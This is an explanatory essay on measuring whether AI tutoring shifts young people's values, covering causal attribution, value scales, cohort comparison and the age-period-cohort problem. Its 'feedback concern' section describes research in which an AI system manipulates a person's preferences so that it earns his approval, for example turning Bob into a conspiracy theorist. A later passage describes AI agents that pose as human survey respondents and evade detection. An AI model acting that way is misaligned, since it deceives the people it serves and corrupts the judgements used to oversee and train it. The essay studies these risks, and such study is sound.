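# How to tell whether AI tutoring is changing a generation's values

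## What would it mean for AI tutoring to change a generation's values?

AI tutoring is teaching, practice or feedback that a conversational AI system gives to pupils, at school or through a school's account. A pupil types a question about photosynthesis or hands in a draft essay, and the system replies with explanations, questions or comments. Several governments now supply such systems to schools nationwide. People usually ask whether pupils learn more with them. Another question is whether years of these conversations also change what young people care about, and whether anyone could distinguish the tutor's influence from that of parents, friends, social media and everything else that changes over the same period.

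Suppose Leena, who is fifteen, is in a class that writes a short essay each week on a moral problem, such as whether a pupil should obey a school rule she thinks unfair. A teacher commented on the drafts until last year, but now an AI tutor does. Week after week, its comments prompt the writer to say what she herself believes is right and seldom mention what she might owe the school. By June, Leena gives more weight to making up her own mind than she did in September, and we want to know whether the tutor caused the change.

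### Values, attitudes and cohorts

Leena's opinion of the school's uniform rule is an attitude, meaning an evaluation of one particular thing, and it may flip when the school changes the uniform. How much she cares about independence compared with obedience in general is a matter of values, the broad and fairly stable priorities that guide many particular judgements. The psychologist Shalom Schwartz makes the same distinction in *Understanding values* (2022), where he writes that values transcend specific actions and situations, whereas attitudes and norms usually refer to specific ones. The documentation of the European Social Survey (2023) gives the examples of obedience and honesty, which may matter at work or in school, in sport, business and politics, with family or with strangers. So if the tutor changed only what Leena thinks about uniforms, it changed an attitude, but if she also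 trusts her own judgement more at her Saturday job and in arguments with her grandmother, one of her values has changed.

People also rank their values. Schwartz distinguishes ten values and arranges them in a circle, with self-direction (independence of thought and action) opposite conformity and tradition. Almost everyone approves of independence and of some obedience. A tutor could change which one Leena puts first when they conflict, even if she still approves of both. Schwartz adds that people are rarely conscious of their values until two of them conflict, which is one reason asking Leena whether the tutor influenced her would not tell us much.

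Value drift is a change over time in the distribution of values in a population, whether the change is good or bad. It can happen even when the average stays the same. For example, an AI tutor's comments might draw both the most rebellious and the most dutiful pupils towards the middle, leaving the class average unchanged but making the pupils' values more alike.

A cohort is a group of people born, or entering school, in the same period, such as everyone who starts upper secondary school in 2026. "Generation" is less precise. The encyclopedia article *Cohort Analysis* recommends keeping it for the relation between parents and children and using "cohort" for a group located in time. When people talk about "a generation's values", they usually mean the values of several neighbouring cohorts compared with those of earlier ones. Demography has long treated cohorts as a possible source of social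 change. *The Cohort as a Concept in the Study of Social Change* (Ryder, 1985) describes the yearly arrival of a new birth cohort as both a possible threat to a society's stability and an opportunity for it to transform. Historical Statistics of the United States lists war, famine, depression and even the advent of television among the events that seem to mark for life those who come of age with them. AI tutoring is a plausible candidate for that list, but it is arriving alongside many other changes.

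### Crediting the tutor

Attribution means showing how much of an observed change would not have happened without a given cause. For Leena this takes two numbers: her score on some measure of independence in June after a year with the tutor, and her score in the same June after a year without it. The second number is the counterfactual. Holland (1986), in *Statistics and Causal Inference*, writes the two outcomes for a person $u$ as $Y_t(u)$ under the treatment and $Y_c(u)$ under the control condition, and defines the effect on that person as

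$$Y_t(u) - Y_c(u).$$

Nobody can observe both terms for the same person. Holland calls this the fundamental problem of causal inference. One of his examples is a fourth grader in a new arithmetic programme: we can't observe the score the same child would have had that year under the old programme.

Comparing Leena in June with Leena in September does not solve the problem. A before-and-after comparison works for a light switch because the room would have stayed dark if nobody had touched it. But fifteen-year-olds change anyway, and many of them might care more about independence in June than in September even without a tutor.

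Researchers can study group averages instead of Leena alone. Some pupils get the tutor and others, the control group, do not. Researchers use the control group's average to estimate what the first group's would have been without the tutor, so the comparison works only if that estimate is accurate. Ivo Visak heads AI Leap, the Estonian national programme that gives upper-secondary pupils an AI learning application. In ERR News' *AI Leap project lead* he describes three groups of pupils: some have consciously decided not to use AI, some are indifferent and use whatever makes schoolwork easier, and some use it deliberately to understand what they missed in class. Comparing users with refusers could mislead a researcher, because a teenager who decides against a tool that everyone around her uses is quite likely already independent-minded. Suppose the refusers average 4.5 on a six-point independence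 scale and the users 4.3. The tutor appears to have lowered independence by 0.2 points. But if the users would have averaged 4.2 without it, the tutor actually raised their independence by 0.1.

Holland's algebra makes the error explicit. If the effect $T$ is the same for every pupil, the difference that a researcher sees between the groups is

$$T + \{E(Y_c \mid \text{users}) - E(Y_c \mid \text{refusers})\},$$

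where $E$ stands for an average. The term in braces is the gap that would have separated the two groups anyway, here 4.2 minus 4.5. Random assignment removes it, apart from the luck of the draw. When a lottery decides who gets the tutor, the independent-minded and the dutiful land in both groups in roughly equal shares, along with the rich and the poor, the keen and the bored, and pupils who differ in ways that no researcher thought to record. The larger the groups, the smaller the accidental differences left over. The result is still an average, and Holland warns that where effects vary a lot between people the average may say little about any one of them. A tutor that pushed half the class towards independence and the other half equally far towards obedience would show an average effect of zero.

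### What 0.1 of a standard deviation looks like

Points on a six-point scale mean little to people who haven't used it, so researchers convert them into standard deviations (SD), a measure of how widely answers vary in the population. Kraft (2020) defines the effect size as the treated group's average minus the control group's average, divided by the standard deviation. If answers on the independence scale have a standard deviation of one point, the tutor's effect of 0.1 points is 0.1 SD. The average would rise by the same amount if ten pupils in every hundred moved up a whole point and the other ninety didn't change.

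If answers follow a bell curve, an effect of 0.1 SD moves the average pupil from the 50th percentile of the control group to about the 54th. In a class of 25, she would overtake one classmate. The What Works Clearinghouse, a US service that reviews education research, reports effects as an "improvement index", the expected change in percentile rank of an average pupil in the comparison group. The change in rank depends on where the pupil starts. In Kraft's example, intensive maths tutoring by people has an effect of 0.23 SD, which is enough to move a pupil from the 50th percentile to the 59th, or from the 10th to the 15th.

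A shift of 0.1 SD would be larger than the average effect in a review of 141 publicly or charitably funded education trials, which was 0.06 SD, and those trials tested programmes designed to change something. Kraft cites the review in arguing that the old rule of thumb, which calls 0.2 SD "small", sets the bar far too high for schools. The rule, he says, rests on a handful of tightly controlled laboratory experiments from the 1960s, mostly on undergraduates. He also expects smaller effects on outcomes that are far from what a programme teaches and that build up over many years, and values fit that description well. No one who knew Leena would notice a shift of 0.1 SD in her values, but the same shift across a whole cohort would be easier to see, particularly at the extremes. The share of pupils more than two standard deviations above the old average would rise from about 2.3 to 2.9 per cent,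 an increase of a quarter.

### One tutor, all of a pupil's AI, or a society full of it

"Does AI tutoring change values?" can stand for at least three questions, and people often answer one with evidence about another.

Leena's head teacher wants to know what effect the school's own AI tutor has. The right comparison is between pupils who have the tutor and similar pupils who don't, with both groups free to use whatever else they like at home. The comparison must also specify what the other pupils get instead, because, as Holland insists, the effect of a cause is always relative to another cause. In England, where the government plans AI tutoring for disadvantaged pupils, human tutors have complained that the tools will lack human oversight, Kenney (2026) reports in *Talk to us before rolling out AI tools, tutors tell DfE*. An AI tutor may show three different effects on the same pupils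 depending on whether it is compared with a human tutor, a worksheet or a different AI tutor.

Leena's parents may care more about the combined effect of all the AI she uses, including the school's tutor, the chatbot on her phone and the summaries in her search results. To measure that, they would need to compare pupils like her with similar young people who use little or no AI anywhere. Such people are scarce and unlikely to be typical. A survey from early 2024 cited in Õpetajate Leht's *Tehisaru ajastul ei tohi ükski õpetaja jääda üksi* (2026) found that 90 per cent of Estonian upper-secondary pupils had already used AI for learning, well before the national programme began. A trial of the school's tutor could find no effect even if AI as a whole had a large effect on these pupils, because both groups in the trial talk to AI at home.

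Living in a society where AI tutoring is widespread can also affect a pupil who never opens a chatbot. Her friends and her teachers' assignments have changed, and perhaps so has her idea of what she will be good for. According to Kuulutaja's *TI-Hüppe esimene õppeaasta*, the AI Leap staff who talked with Estonian pupils found them wondering whether their own creativity has any value if AI seems to do many tasks better. Comparing pupils within the same society cannot detect this effect, since both groups live with it. *Potential outcomes and causal estimands* explains that the standard calculation assumes each person's outcome depends only on her own treatment. Suppose the tutor raises independence by 0.3 SD among the pupils who have it, and their influence raises it by 0.2 SD among classmates in the control group. The trial would then show a difference of only 0.1 SD. To measure the rest,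 a researcher has to compare whole schools, regions or countries, or the same country at different times, and each of those comparisons brings in other differences that random assignment has not evened out.

### When drift is not harm

If a good trial showed that the tutor made Leena's class more independent-minded, that wouldn't necessarily mean anything had gone wrong. Schools exist to change people, and a year of moral essays that left every pupil's priorities unchanged might count as a failure. Judging whether a change is welcome requires a further standard, which can't be derived from the measurement.

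One consideration is how the change came about. The tutor may have given Leena reasons that she could examine and reject, or it may have steadily rewarded one kind of answer until she produced it without thinking. Another is whether a strong case for keeping a rule she dislikes could still change her mind. A third is consent. Leena's parents agreed to essay feedback, but perhaps nobody told them, or her, that the feedback leaned one way. The question also arises at national level. In Eesti Elu's *Estonia Among the First to Nationally Integrate AI into Schools*, Visak worries that the cultural context pupils get from using AI in Estonian often reflects "Silicon Valley's norms". AI Leap describes the programme's risk analysis, by the University of Tartu's Centre for Ethics, as partly meant to support "the values of Estonian education". Those values provide a public standard of a sort, though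 an Estonian parent could reject some of them too.

Pupils' approval after tutoring is weaker evidence than it looks that any change in their values was good, because the tutoring may also have changed what they approve of. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, imagine Alice, who asks an AI assistant to help her avoid unhealthy food. The assistant instead soothes her worries about health until she happily eats what she likes. She endorses the result, though it would have horrified her beforehand. They also show that the same mathematical model can describe influence that looks sinister or influence that looks desirable, depending only on the story attached to it. If that is right, before-and-after scores alone cannot distinguish indoctrination from learning.

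### The feedback concern

AI alignment researchers, who try to make AI systems act as people would want, have their own reason to ask about drift. Much of their work relies on human judgement: people rate a system's answers, and developers train the system towards the answers people prefer. If the same systems also teach the people who later do the rating, the ratings are no longer independent of the systems they are used to train. In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) gave the name "auto-induced distributional shift" to a change that an algorithm causes in the distribution of its own inputs. A news recommender, for instance, can raise its score by getting better at predicting what its readers will click or by making those readers easier to predict. In their simulations, adding an outer layer of training that kept copying the best-performing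 recommenders made the simulated users' interests drift earlier, faster and further, although the stated goal had not changed. They do not call such shifts bad in themselves, and they say explicitly that they would not want to prevent changes in preference that come from good arguments or evidence.

Carroll and colleagues extend the problem to alignment methods. In their toy example, an AI system can turn a man named Bob into a conspiracy theorist. The first push loses the system 100 points because Bob dislikes it, but every later push earns 100 because by then he approves. A system that maximises Bob's approval over more than two steps therefore always pushes. Holding the system to Bob's original preferences doesn't solve the problem in general, because it can lock in whatever he wanted at the start. Each of the eight definitions of alignment they compare either permits influence that seems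 undesirable or is so cautious that the system often can't do anything. Neither paper studied tutors or schoolchildren, so they give a reason to measure drift but no evidence that it is happening. In schools, the problem could arise without any scheming. A developer could ask a panel of eighteen-year-olds, including Leena, how an AI system should advise someone who faces an unfair rule, and part of her answer would have come from the developer's own tutor.

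### How many pupils this concerns

OpenAI (2026), which supplies several national programmes, says that over a million students in Jordan have "engaged" the AI education assistant Siraj, but "engaged" could mean anything from one visit to daily use. Estonia shows how far access and use can differ. OpenAI says its school product reaches over 20,000 students there. ERR News' *€2 million tender seeks developer of schools AI learning platform* cites a count of about 3,200 who actively use the programme's platform each week, roughly one in six of those with a licence, while the tender for its next supplier calls for capacity for up to 42,000.

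## How are young people's values measured, and when can two cohorts be compared?

Leena's scores in September and June came from an imagined independence scale, and real scales are less direct. In the Portrait Values Questionnaire (PVQ), which is based on Schwartz's theory, a pupil reads short descriptions of other people and marks how much each one is like her, from 1 ("not like me at all") to 6 ("very much like me"). *Comparing results of an exact vs. an approximate (Bayesian) measurement invariance test* (Cieciuch, Davidov and colleagues, 2014) gives the example items "Freedom to choose what he does is important to him" for self-direction and "Obeying all the laws is important to her" for conformity. The European Social Survey uses a version with 21 items. The longest version has 57, three for each of 19 narrower values.

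Some pupils tick high numbers for everything. Researchers therefore subtract a pupil's average across all items from her score on each value, which shows how important that value is to her relative to the others. If Leena averages 4.5 overall and 5.2 on self-direction, her centred score for self-direction is 0.7. Because centred scores are relative to the pupil's own average, when one goes up, at least one other must come down.

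Researchers use pictures to measure younger children's values. In *Children's personal values and their behavior in the classroom*, Scholz-Kuhn, Makarova and colleagues (2025) gave Swiss first-graders 20 stickers, two for each of Schwartz's ten values, showing the same character doing different things. The children sorted the stickers into five levels, from "very important" to "not at all important". *Value incoherence precedes value change* (Daniel, Bardi and colleagues, 2024) illustrates self-direction at this age with a child who invents decorations for her room. It also describes an animated version for children who can't read yet, in which they watch five clips at a time and pick the one most like them and the one least like them.

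Two big international surveys ask related questions. The World Values Survey interviews adults and asks them to choose up to five qualities that children should learn at home, from a list that includes independence and obedience. Leena is too young to take part, and what respondents think children should learn may differ from what they want for themselves. The International Civic and Citizenship Education Study (ICCS) surveys pupils at about fourteen. It asks, for example, how far they agree that men and women should have equal opportunities to take part in government, but this measures an attitude rather than a value.

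Economists prefer to measure values by watching what people do with money. In a dictator game, a pupil receives perhaps ten euros and decides how much to give a stranger. In a trust game, she sends some of the money to another player, the experimenter triples it, and the other player decides how much to send back. The amount she sends measures her trust. *An Empirical Comparison of Human Value Models* used a similar but cheaper task, in which participants chose repeatedly among three ways of dividing points between themselves and an unknown person.

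### Noise and ordinary growing up

All these scores contain noise, which makes effects look smaller. The usual measure of noise in questionnaires is Cronbach's alpha, which is close to 1 when people's answers to the items of a scale rise and fall together and close to 0 when they don't. In *The Theory of Individual Values in the Chinese Population*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) gave the 57-item PVQ to 9,590 people aged 11 to 60. Among those aged 14 to 17, alpha was 0.75 for self-direction in thought but only 0.46 for humility. In the same age group, alpha ranged from 0.80 to 0.89 for four broad groups of values: openness to change (which includes self-direction), conservation (which includes conformity and tradition), self-enhancement (power and achievement) and self-transcendence (concern for others and for nature).

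If alpha is a fair estimate of reliability, an effect in standard deviations shrinks by its square root:

$$d_{\text{observed}} = d_{\text{true}}\sqrt{\alpha}.$$

So a tutor that truly moved every value by 0.1 SD would appear to move humility by 0.068 SD and openness to change by 0.092 SD.

Alpha can also be low because a scale is short and its items cover different topics. In the 20-item questionnaire that Gvirtz, Montecchi and colleagues (2025) analysed in *Human Values Across the Lifespan*, alpha for security was 0.29. One of its two security items is about being organised and the other about stable government, and it isn't obvious why someone who wants the first should want the second. Alpha also doesn't measure whether the same pupil would give the same answers next month. *Personal values in adolescence and their associations with metabolic biomarkers in adulthood* reports one-month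 correlations of 0.56 to 0.73 for most items in a Japanese questionnaire and 0.37 for one, but the respondents were adults recalling what had mattered to them at fifteen or sixteen.

Values also change without any tutor, sometimes quickly in childhood. Scholz-Kuhn and colleagues surveyed 1,342 children in 96 classrooms four times over about a year and a half. The average score for self-enhancement fell from −0.38 to −0.79. The standard deviation (SD) at the start was 0.68, so the score fell by 0.6 SD, six times the effect we imagined for Leena's tutor. Openness to change rose by about 0.3 SD. The surveys took place in 2021 and 2022, so the pandemic may account for some of these changes.

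Summarising earlier studies, Gvirtz and colleagues write that openness to change and self-enhancement rise during adolescence while conservation and self-transcendence fall or stop rising, and that the pattern reverses in adulthood. Leena's tutor pushes her values in the same direction as adolescence, so to separate the two effects, researchers must compare her with pupils of her own age surveyed on the same dates.

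The choice of comparison group also matters, because some pupils' values are more likely to change than others'. Daniel and colleagues pooled 13 samples with 7,126 children and adolescents and measured how well each child's priorities fitted Schwartz's circle. A child who rates achievement very high but power, its neighbour on the circle, very low fits badly. Children with a poor fit at the first survey changed more afterwards, with pooled correlations between 0.15 and 0.40 depending on the method. Careless answering could explain some of this, since a pupil who ticks boxes at random is likely to fit badly at the first survey and appear to have changed by the next.

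### When the same answer means something else

A control group of the same age accounts for changes that come with growing up. But if we compare Leena's cohort with pupils who were fifteen a decade earlier, the words in the questionnaire may have changed meaning in between, even though both cohorts answered the same one.

The standard model, as *Education and Attitudes Toward Migration in a Cross Country Perspective* sets it out, treats an answer as a straight-line function of the thing we want to measure. For item $i$ and person $j$ in group $g$,

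$$y_{ijg} = \tau_{ig} + \lambda_{ig}\,\eta_j + \varepsilon_{ijg}.$$

Here $\eta_j$ is how strongly the person holds the value, and $\varepsilon$ is random error. The loading $\lambda$ is how many points the answer rises when the value is one unit stronger. The intercept $\tau$ is the answer we expect from someone whose $\eta_j$ is zero, and we can set zero to be the average.

Measurement invariance has three levels. Configural invariance requires that the same items belong together in both groups. Metric invariance also requires equal loadings, and scalar invariance requires equal intercepts as well. Cieciuch and colleagues explain that metric invariance is enough for comparing how a value relates to other things, such as whether conformity goes with church attendance in both cohorts. Researchers need scalar invariance to compare the cohorts' averages.

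Suppose a conformity scale has three items, about obeying laws, following rules when nobody is watching, and respecting authority. The 2016 and 2026 cohorts value conformity equally, so the average $\eta$ is zero in both, and every item has an intercept of 4.0 in 2016. Pupils in 2026 read the first two items the same way, but "authority" now makes them think of politicians instead of parents and teachers. As a result, their average answer to that item is 3.4, and the scale average falls from 4.0 to $(4.0 + 4.0 + 3.4)/3 = 3.8$. If the scale has a standard deviation of one point, this is a drop of 0.2 SD even though the two cohorts value conformity equally.

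In this example, only an intercept changed. A loading would change if "authority" became so vague that dutiful and rebellious pupils answered the item almost alike. The structure can also change. The older cohort might have taken "privacy" to mean a closed bedroom door, so that their answers about it correlated with those about self-direction. If the younger cohort takes it to mean protection from data theft, their answers will correlate with those about security instead, and an average over the old set of items will no longer measure a single value.

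Dergaa, Chalghaf and colleagues (2026) argue in *Measuring minds across generations* that shifts in what words mean between generations are widespread. They write that "friend" once meant someone nearby whom one met face to face and can now mean someone one has never met, and that "successful" has moved from having a steady job and a house towards personal fulfilment. The article is theoretical and its literature is hand-picked, so these examples are better read as hypotheses than as findings. Barni and Knafo tested whether parents and their adolescent children in 381 Italian families meant the same things by Schwartz's values. The two generations distinguished a similar number of dimensions, with some inconsistencies.

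The Chinese study contains a more formal test. Wang and colleagues fitted the model to seven age groups, first with free loadings and intercepts, then with equal loadings, then with equal intercepts as well, and measured how much the fit worsened at each step. Their main index has a maximum of 1, and they count a drop of more than 0.02 as substantial. Equal loadings lowered the index by at most 0.012. Equal intercepts lowered it by a further 0.024 to 0.032 for all four broad groups of values, so they conclude that researchers can't directly compare the age groups' priorities. A comparison of men and women passed the same test easily. The result is a reason for caution in comparing cohorts, but it is imperfect evidence because the groups differed in age as well as year of birth, and the schoolchildren filled in paper forms in class while the adults answered online and received a personal report.

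When full invariance fails, researchers can often still make part of the comparison. Under partial invariance, at least two items per value keep equal loadings and intercepts across cohorts, and the model lets the others differ. *Revising the self-report strengths and difficulties questionnaire for cross-country comparisons* demonstrates the procedure on a mental health questionnaire for adolescents, freeing the worst-fitting item and checking the fit before moving to the next. In our example, freeing "authority" removes the false drop. Longer scales help because they leave more items to compare. But the method needs some items whose meaning hasn't changed. If most items on a scale have changed in the same way, the procedure may wrongly identify the one stable item as the one that changed.

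A looser test, for approximate invariance, allows every loading and intercept to differ slightly between groups, provided the differences scatter around zero. Cieciuch and colleagues applied both tests to data from eight countries. Under the exact test, 10 of the 19 values reached scalar invariance, and under the approximate test all 19 did. That is encouraging, but a more lenient test was bound to pass more values. The researchers also cite simulations in which a variance of 0.01 or 0.05 in these differences did no harm. A variance of 0.01 means a typical difference of a tenth of a point, which could matter to someone looking for an effect of 0.1 SD if the differences are all in the same direction.

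Anchoring vignettes use information from outside the measurement model to correct for differences in how cohorts interpret a question. Pupils in both cohorts read about the same invented person, say Mari, who follows her coach's instructions even when she thinks they are wrong, and they rate how much Mari respects authority. Since the description is identical in 2016 and 2026, if the later cohort rates Mari 0.6 points lower, researchers can attribute the gap to a different interpretation of "respects authority" and correct pupils' ratings of themselves. This works only if the 2016 survey included the vignette, pupils apply the phrase to Mari as they apply it to themselves, and both cohorts picture the same Mari.

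### When AI gets into the answers

Leena's tutor has spent a year encouraging her to say what she herself believes. When she fills in a questionnaire in June about how much she resembles someone who makes up his own mind, she knows which answer sounds good. She might tick it without having changed her priorities, particularly if the survey arrives through the same school account as the tutor. It helps if researchers run the session themselves and promise that no teacher will see individual answers. Tasks like the sticker sorting also help, because a child can't put everything at the top. Games go further, because a pupil who has only learned to sound generous has to give something up to act generously.

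A chatbot may also answer a survey in a young person's place. For *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, Westwood (2025) built an "autonomous synthetic respondent" that completes surveys while posing as a person. He argues that researchers can no longer assume a coherent answer comes from a human, and warns that such systems can be "trivially programmed to systematically bias online survey outcomes" (quoted in Euronews, 2025).

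Showing that a machine can get through a survey doesn't tell us how many do. Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) accept that AI poses potential problems for surveys but argue that Westwood overstates his case and treats distinct risks as one. The journal that published Westwood's paper rejected their reply. One member of the group works for Prolific, which recruits people for online studies, and another used to advise it. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* (2026) covered a study that found they were not yet doing so. Two of the study's researchers also work for Prolific, although an outside researcher, Natalia Pinzón, called the analysis rigorous. She saw coordinated fraud by humans, some of whom use chatbots, as a broader problem.

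This dispute is about online respondents in general. Pupils like Leena have less to gain from fraud, but they may have a chatbot open in another tab, and even a few pupils using it to answer could ruin a study. Suppose one tutored pupil in ten has a chatbot fill in the survey, no untutored pupil does, and the chatbot's answers are one standard deviation more independent-minded than the pupils' own would have been. The tutored group's average then rises by 0.1 SD, which is as large as the effect we hoped to detect.

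AI-assisted survey answers are hard to detect afterwards. Wang, Mamaev and Leckie (2026), in *Towards Detecting AI-Assisted Responses in Online Surveys*, found that existing text detectors easily spot naive use of AI, but their accuracy falls towards chance when an AI agent maintains a consistent persona throughout a survey. Combining several cues from the agents' behaviour across the whole survey worked better than the best detector. *A Penny for Your Prompts* (2026) reports experiments that recorded keystrokes, mouse movements and switches between browser tabs. Its recommendations include keystroke tracking, open-ended attention checks and direct questions about AI use. It also recommends telling people not to use AI, though such instructions had less impact in the experiments than other measures.

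Much of this is little use for the PVQ, because pupils only click numbers and write nothing. Supervising the session is the simpler remedy. Scholz-Kuhn and colleagues sent trained assistants into classrooms with paper questionnaires, and each round took two lessons. They had also tried a digital version on 303 children in case the pandemic kept them out of classrooms, but dropped those data because the tool didn't suit the age group.

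Answers to open-ended questions can also mislead when respondents use AI to write them. Zhang, Xu and Alvero (2025) studied this practice, and the homogenisation that can come with it, in *Generative AI Meets Open-Ended Survey Responses*. If a whole class uses the same chatbot to phrase its views, the answers may grow more alike while the pupils' values stay as varied as before. A researcher could easily mistake this for a shift in which the values of both rebels and conformists move towards the middle.

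A pupil who answers honestly, alone and on paper may still use words the way her chatbot does. If the tutor mostly says "authority" when it means unjustified power, tutored pupils may rate themselves lower on respecting authority than classmates with the same values. Random assignment doesn't prevent this, because the tutoring causes the difference in how pupils interpret the word. So researchers should test invariance between tutored and untutored pupils as well as between cohorts, and give the vignettes to both groups.

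Researchers can also look at behaviour, a check that depends less on the pupil's vocabulary. In the Swiss study, teachers rated each child on statements such as "Obeys the rules in class". But Scholz-Kuhn and colleagues found that these ratings hardly changed while the children's values changed considerably, and that values only weakly predicted later behaviour. If Leena's questionnaire answers shift but her behaviour doesn't, her values may not have changed, or she may have had no chance to act on the new ones.

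### Fifty-seven chances to find something

By convention, researchers call a difference significant if chance alone would produce one at least that large less than 5 per cent of the time. Test all 57 items of the PVQ on a tutor that does nothing, and you should expect almost three significant differences ($57 \times 0.05 = 2.85$). If the tests were independent, the chance of at least one would be

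$$1 - 0.95^{57} \approx 0.95.$$

Items overlap, so the true figure is somewhat different, but a researcher who looks through the list will probably have something to report.

Combining items into indices reduces the number of tests, and so the chance of at least one false positive. The same formula puts that chance at 62 per cent for 19 values and 19 per cent for the four broad groups. The broad groups are also measured more reliably, but opposite movements within them can cancel. A tutor that made pupils more curious but less interested in fun might leave their overall score for openness to change the same. Gvirtz and colleagues found that single items held information about people's ages that the broader scores lost, and the same could be true of a tutor's effects.

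Preregistration means that researchers publish their choice of outcomes and their analysis plan before the data come in. Leena's researchers might name self-direction as their main outcome, because the tutor's comments tend to favour it, and label everything else exploratory. Nobody could then present an unexpected fall in humility as the effect the study was designed to test.

For the exploratory outcomes, researchers can control the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of false positives among the results they report as significant. The usual method, the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, ranks the $m$ p-values from smallest to largest and compares the $k$-th with a threshold of $0.05 \times k/m$. The last p-value below its threshold counts as significant, and so do all the smaller ones. Suppose a study tests 19 values, and the three smallest p-values are 0.001, 0.004 and 0.03,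 with the rest above 0.05. The first three thresholds are about 0.0026, 0.0053 and 0.0079, so the first two results are significant and the third isn't, though it would have been if tested alone. The older Bonferroni correction uses the 0.0026 threshold for every result, so it would have kept only the first.

These corrections account only for chance. If tutored pupils interpret the word "authority" differently from their classmates, the resulting false difference in values will pass all of these tests, and a larger sample will make it more statistically significant.

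## What can surveys of successive cohorts show?

Suppose researchers have solved these measurement problems, and a country's adults value independence more in 2026 than they did in 2016. Some adults may have changed their minds. Alternatively, hardly anyone may have done so, and the average rose because older people died and younger people with different priorities reached adulthood. If AI tutoring changes a generation's values, much of the effect on the country should come from cohorts like Leena's replacing cohorts that never had an AI tutor.

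Firebaugh, in *Where does social change come from?*, shows how to separate individual change from population turnover using repeated surveys, and applies the method to Americans' attitudes to gender roles between 1972 and 1988. In the usual linear version, researchers pool the surveys and fit

$$\text{value} = a + b \times \text{survey year} + c \times \text{birth year}.$$

The slope $b$ is the yearly change within a cohort, and $c$ is the difference between people born a year apart. The change in the national average is then roughly

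$$b \times \Delta(\text{survey year}) + c \times \Delta(\text{average birth year}),$$

where the first term is individual change and the second is turnover. Say $b$ is 0.01 points a year on our independence scale and $c$ is 0.02. Between 2016 and 2026 the average age of adults rises from 48 to 49, so their average birth year moves from 1968 to 1977. Individual change contributes $10 \times 0.01 = 0.10$ points and turnover $9 \times 0.02 = 0.18$, a total of 0.28.

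Real changes in opinion also often combine cohort turnover with changes within cohorts. In 1972 over 40 per cent of American adults supported a law against interracial marriage. Three decades later so few did that the General Social Survey (GSS), a long-running survey of American adults, dropped the question. *Visualizing the Dynamics of Opinion Change* finds that both turnover and changes within cohorts contributed to the decline, in proportions that varied over time. In *Communism, Conformity, Cohorts, and Categories*, Davis compared American tolerance of communists and atheists in 1954 and 1972–73, and attributed less than half of the increase to newer cohorts, including the effect of their better education.

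### How much do adults change?

Turnover can bring lasting change to a society only if people keep much of what they valued when they were young. Kiley and Vaisey (2020), in *Measuring Stability and Change in Personal Culture Using Panel Data*, tested this on 183 attitudes and behaviours from the GSS, among people who answered the same questions three times, two years apart. They checked whether changed answers lasted. If someone switches from "no" to "yes" between the first and second interviews because of a passing mood or a slip, the third answer is as likely to match the first as the second. If she has really changed her mind, she should say "yes" again.

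One question was whether a woman pregnant as a result of rape should be able to have a legal abortion. Of 2,259 people, 257 changed their answer between the first two interviews. If all those changes were temporary, about 129 people would have repeated their new answer in the third interview, but 147 did. The difference of about 18 people, less than 1 per cent of the sample, is evidence of lasting change. Kiley and Vaisey found no such evidence for about 40 per cent of the items, and found it in no more than 5 per cent of the sample for any item.

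The exceptions included all six questions about gay rights, which showed some lasting change at a time when the issue was prominent in American politics. Trends that look alike in a national average can have different sources. Support for gay marriage and for legal marijuana both changed considerably in recent years, but Kiley and Vaisey conclude that many individuals changed their minds about marriage, while turnover accounts for most of the change on marijuana.

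Age mattered on only some questions. For general trust in people and for political views, there was lasting change among adults under 30 but not among older ones. On eight other items, older people changed more. The youngest people in the GSS were 18, so the study can't show how much they had changed at Leena's age. Few of its items measure values in our sense. Small changes can also add up. If a different 1 per cent of people changed every two years, 10 per cent would have changed after twenty years.

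*Change in personal culture over the life course* (2023) makes a related objection, that the evidence for stability comes from panels too short to catch changes after major life transitions. It uses six long-running panels and a model that allows for both early imprinting and later change. If people can still change after such transitions, a survey of Leena's cohort at fifteen is a poor guide to what its members will value at forty.

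### Age, period and cohort

The decomposition has no separate term for age, though people might become less independent-minded as they grow older, whatever their cohort. We can't simply add one, because birth year equals survey year minus age, so any two of the three determine the third. Social scientists call this the age-period-cohort problem, where "period" means the date of the survey and covers whatever affects everyone at that time.

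To see what goes wrong, write the value as a sum of three straight-line effects, with slopes $\alpha$ for age, $\pi$ for period and $\gamma$ for cohort. Replacing birth year with survey year minus age gives

$$\text{value} = \mu + (\alpha - \gamma)\,\text{age} + (\pi + \gamma)\,\text{survey year}.$$

However many people researchers survey, they can estimate only the two combinations in brackets. Suppose that among people surveyed in the same year, independence falls by 0.02 points per year of age, and that among people of the same age it rises by 0.03 points per survey year. Two quite different accounts fit:

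| | Age slope | Period slope | Cohort slope |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Cohorts differ | 0 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Cohorts do not differ | −0.02 | 0.03 | 0 |

The first row is our earlier example, in which ageing has no effect and each cohort is more independent-minded than the one before. In the second row, whatever happened between 2016 and 2026 pushed Leena's grandmother towards independence as strongly as it pushed Leena's cohort, but ageing reversed two-thirds of her grandmother's gain. Both rows predict that the national average will rise by 0.28 points and that fifteen-year-olds will score 0.3 points higher in 2026 than in 2016.

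Following the same people over time doesn't distinguish the two accounts either. Each adult gains 0.1 points over ten years in both, because a panel of one cohort measures the sum of the age and period slopes (Fosse and Winship 2019, *Analyzing Age-Period-Cohort Data*). Studies that follow a single birth cohort from infancy have this limitation too, although they can record a child's values before the child first uses an AI tutor.

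A more sophisticated model won't help either. *Systematic simulation of age-period-cohort analysis* (2023) shows that you can raise both the age and cohort slopes by any amount and lower the period slope by the same amount without changing the fit. According to *The Age-Period-Cohort-Interaction Model for Describing and Investigating Inter-Cohort Deviations* (2019), using random effects or unequal age groups can't solve the problem. Fosse and Winship show that one popular multilevel model typically sets the cohort slope close to zero. A researcher who used it might report no steady trend across cohorts when that result came largely from the model's assumptions.

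The problem affects only the straight-line parts. Fosse and Winship stress that researchers can estimate bends and jumps without deciding which slopes are correct. If independence rose slowly from one birth year to the next and then jumped among the first pupils to have AI tutors, the jump would appear in either account. AI tutoring is arriving fast enough in some countries that such a jump is possible.

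### What assumptions buy

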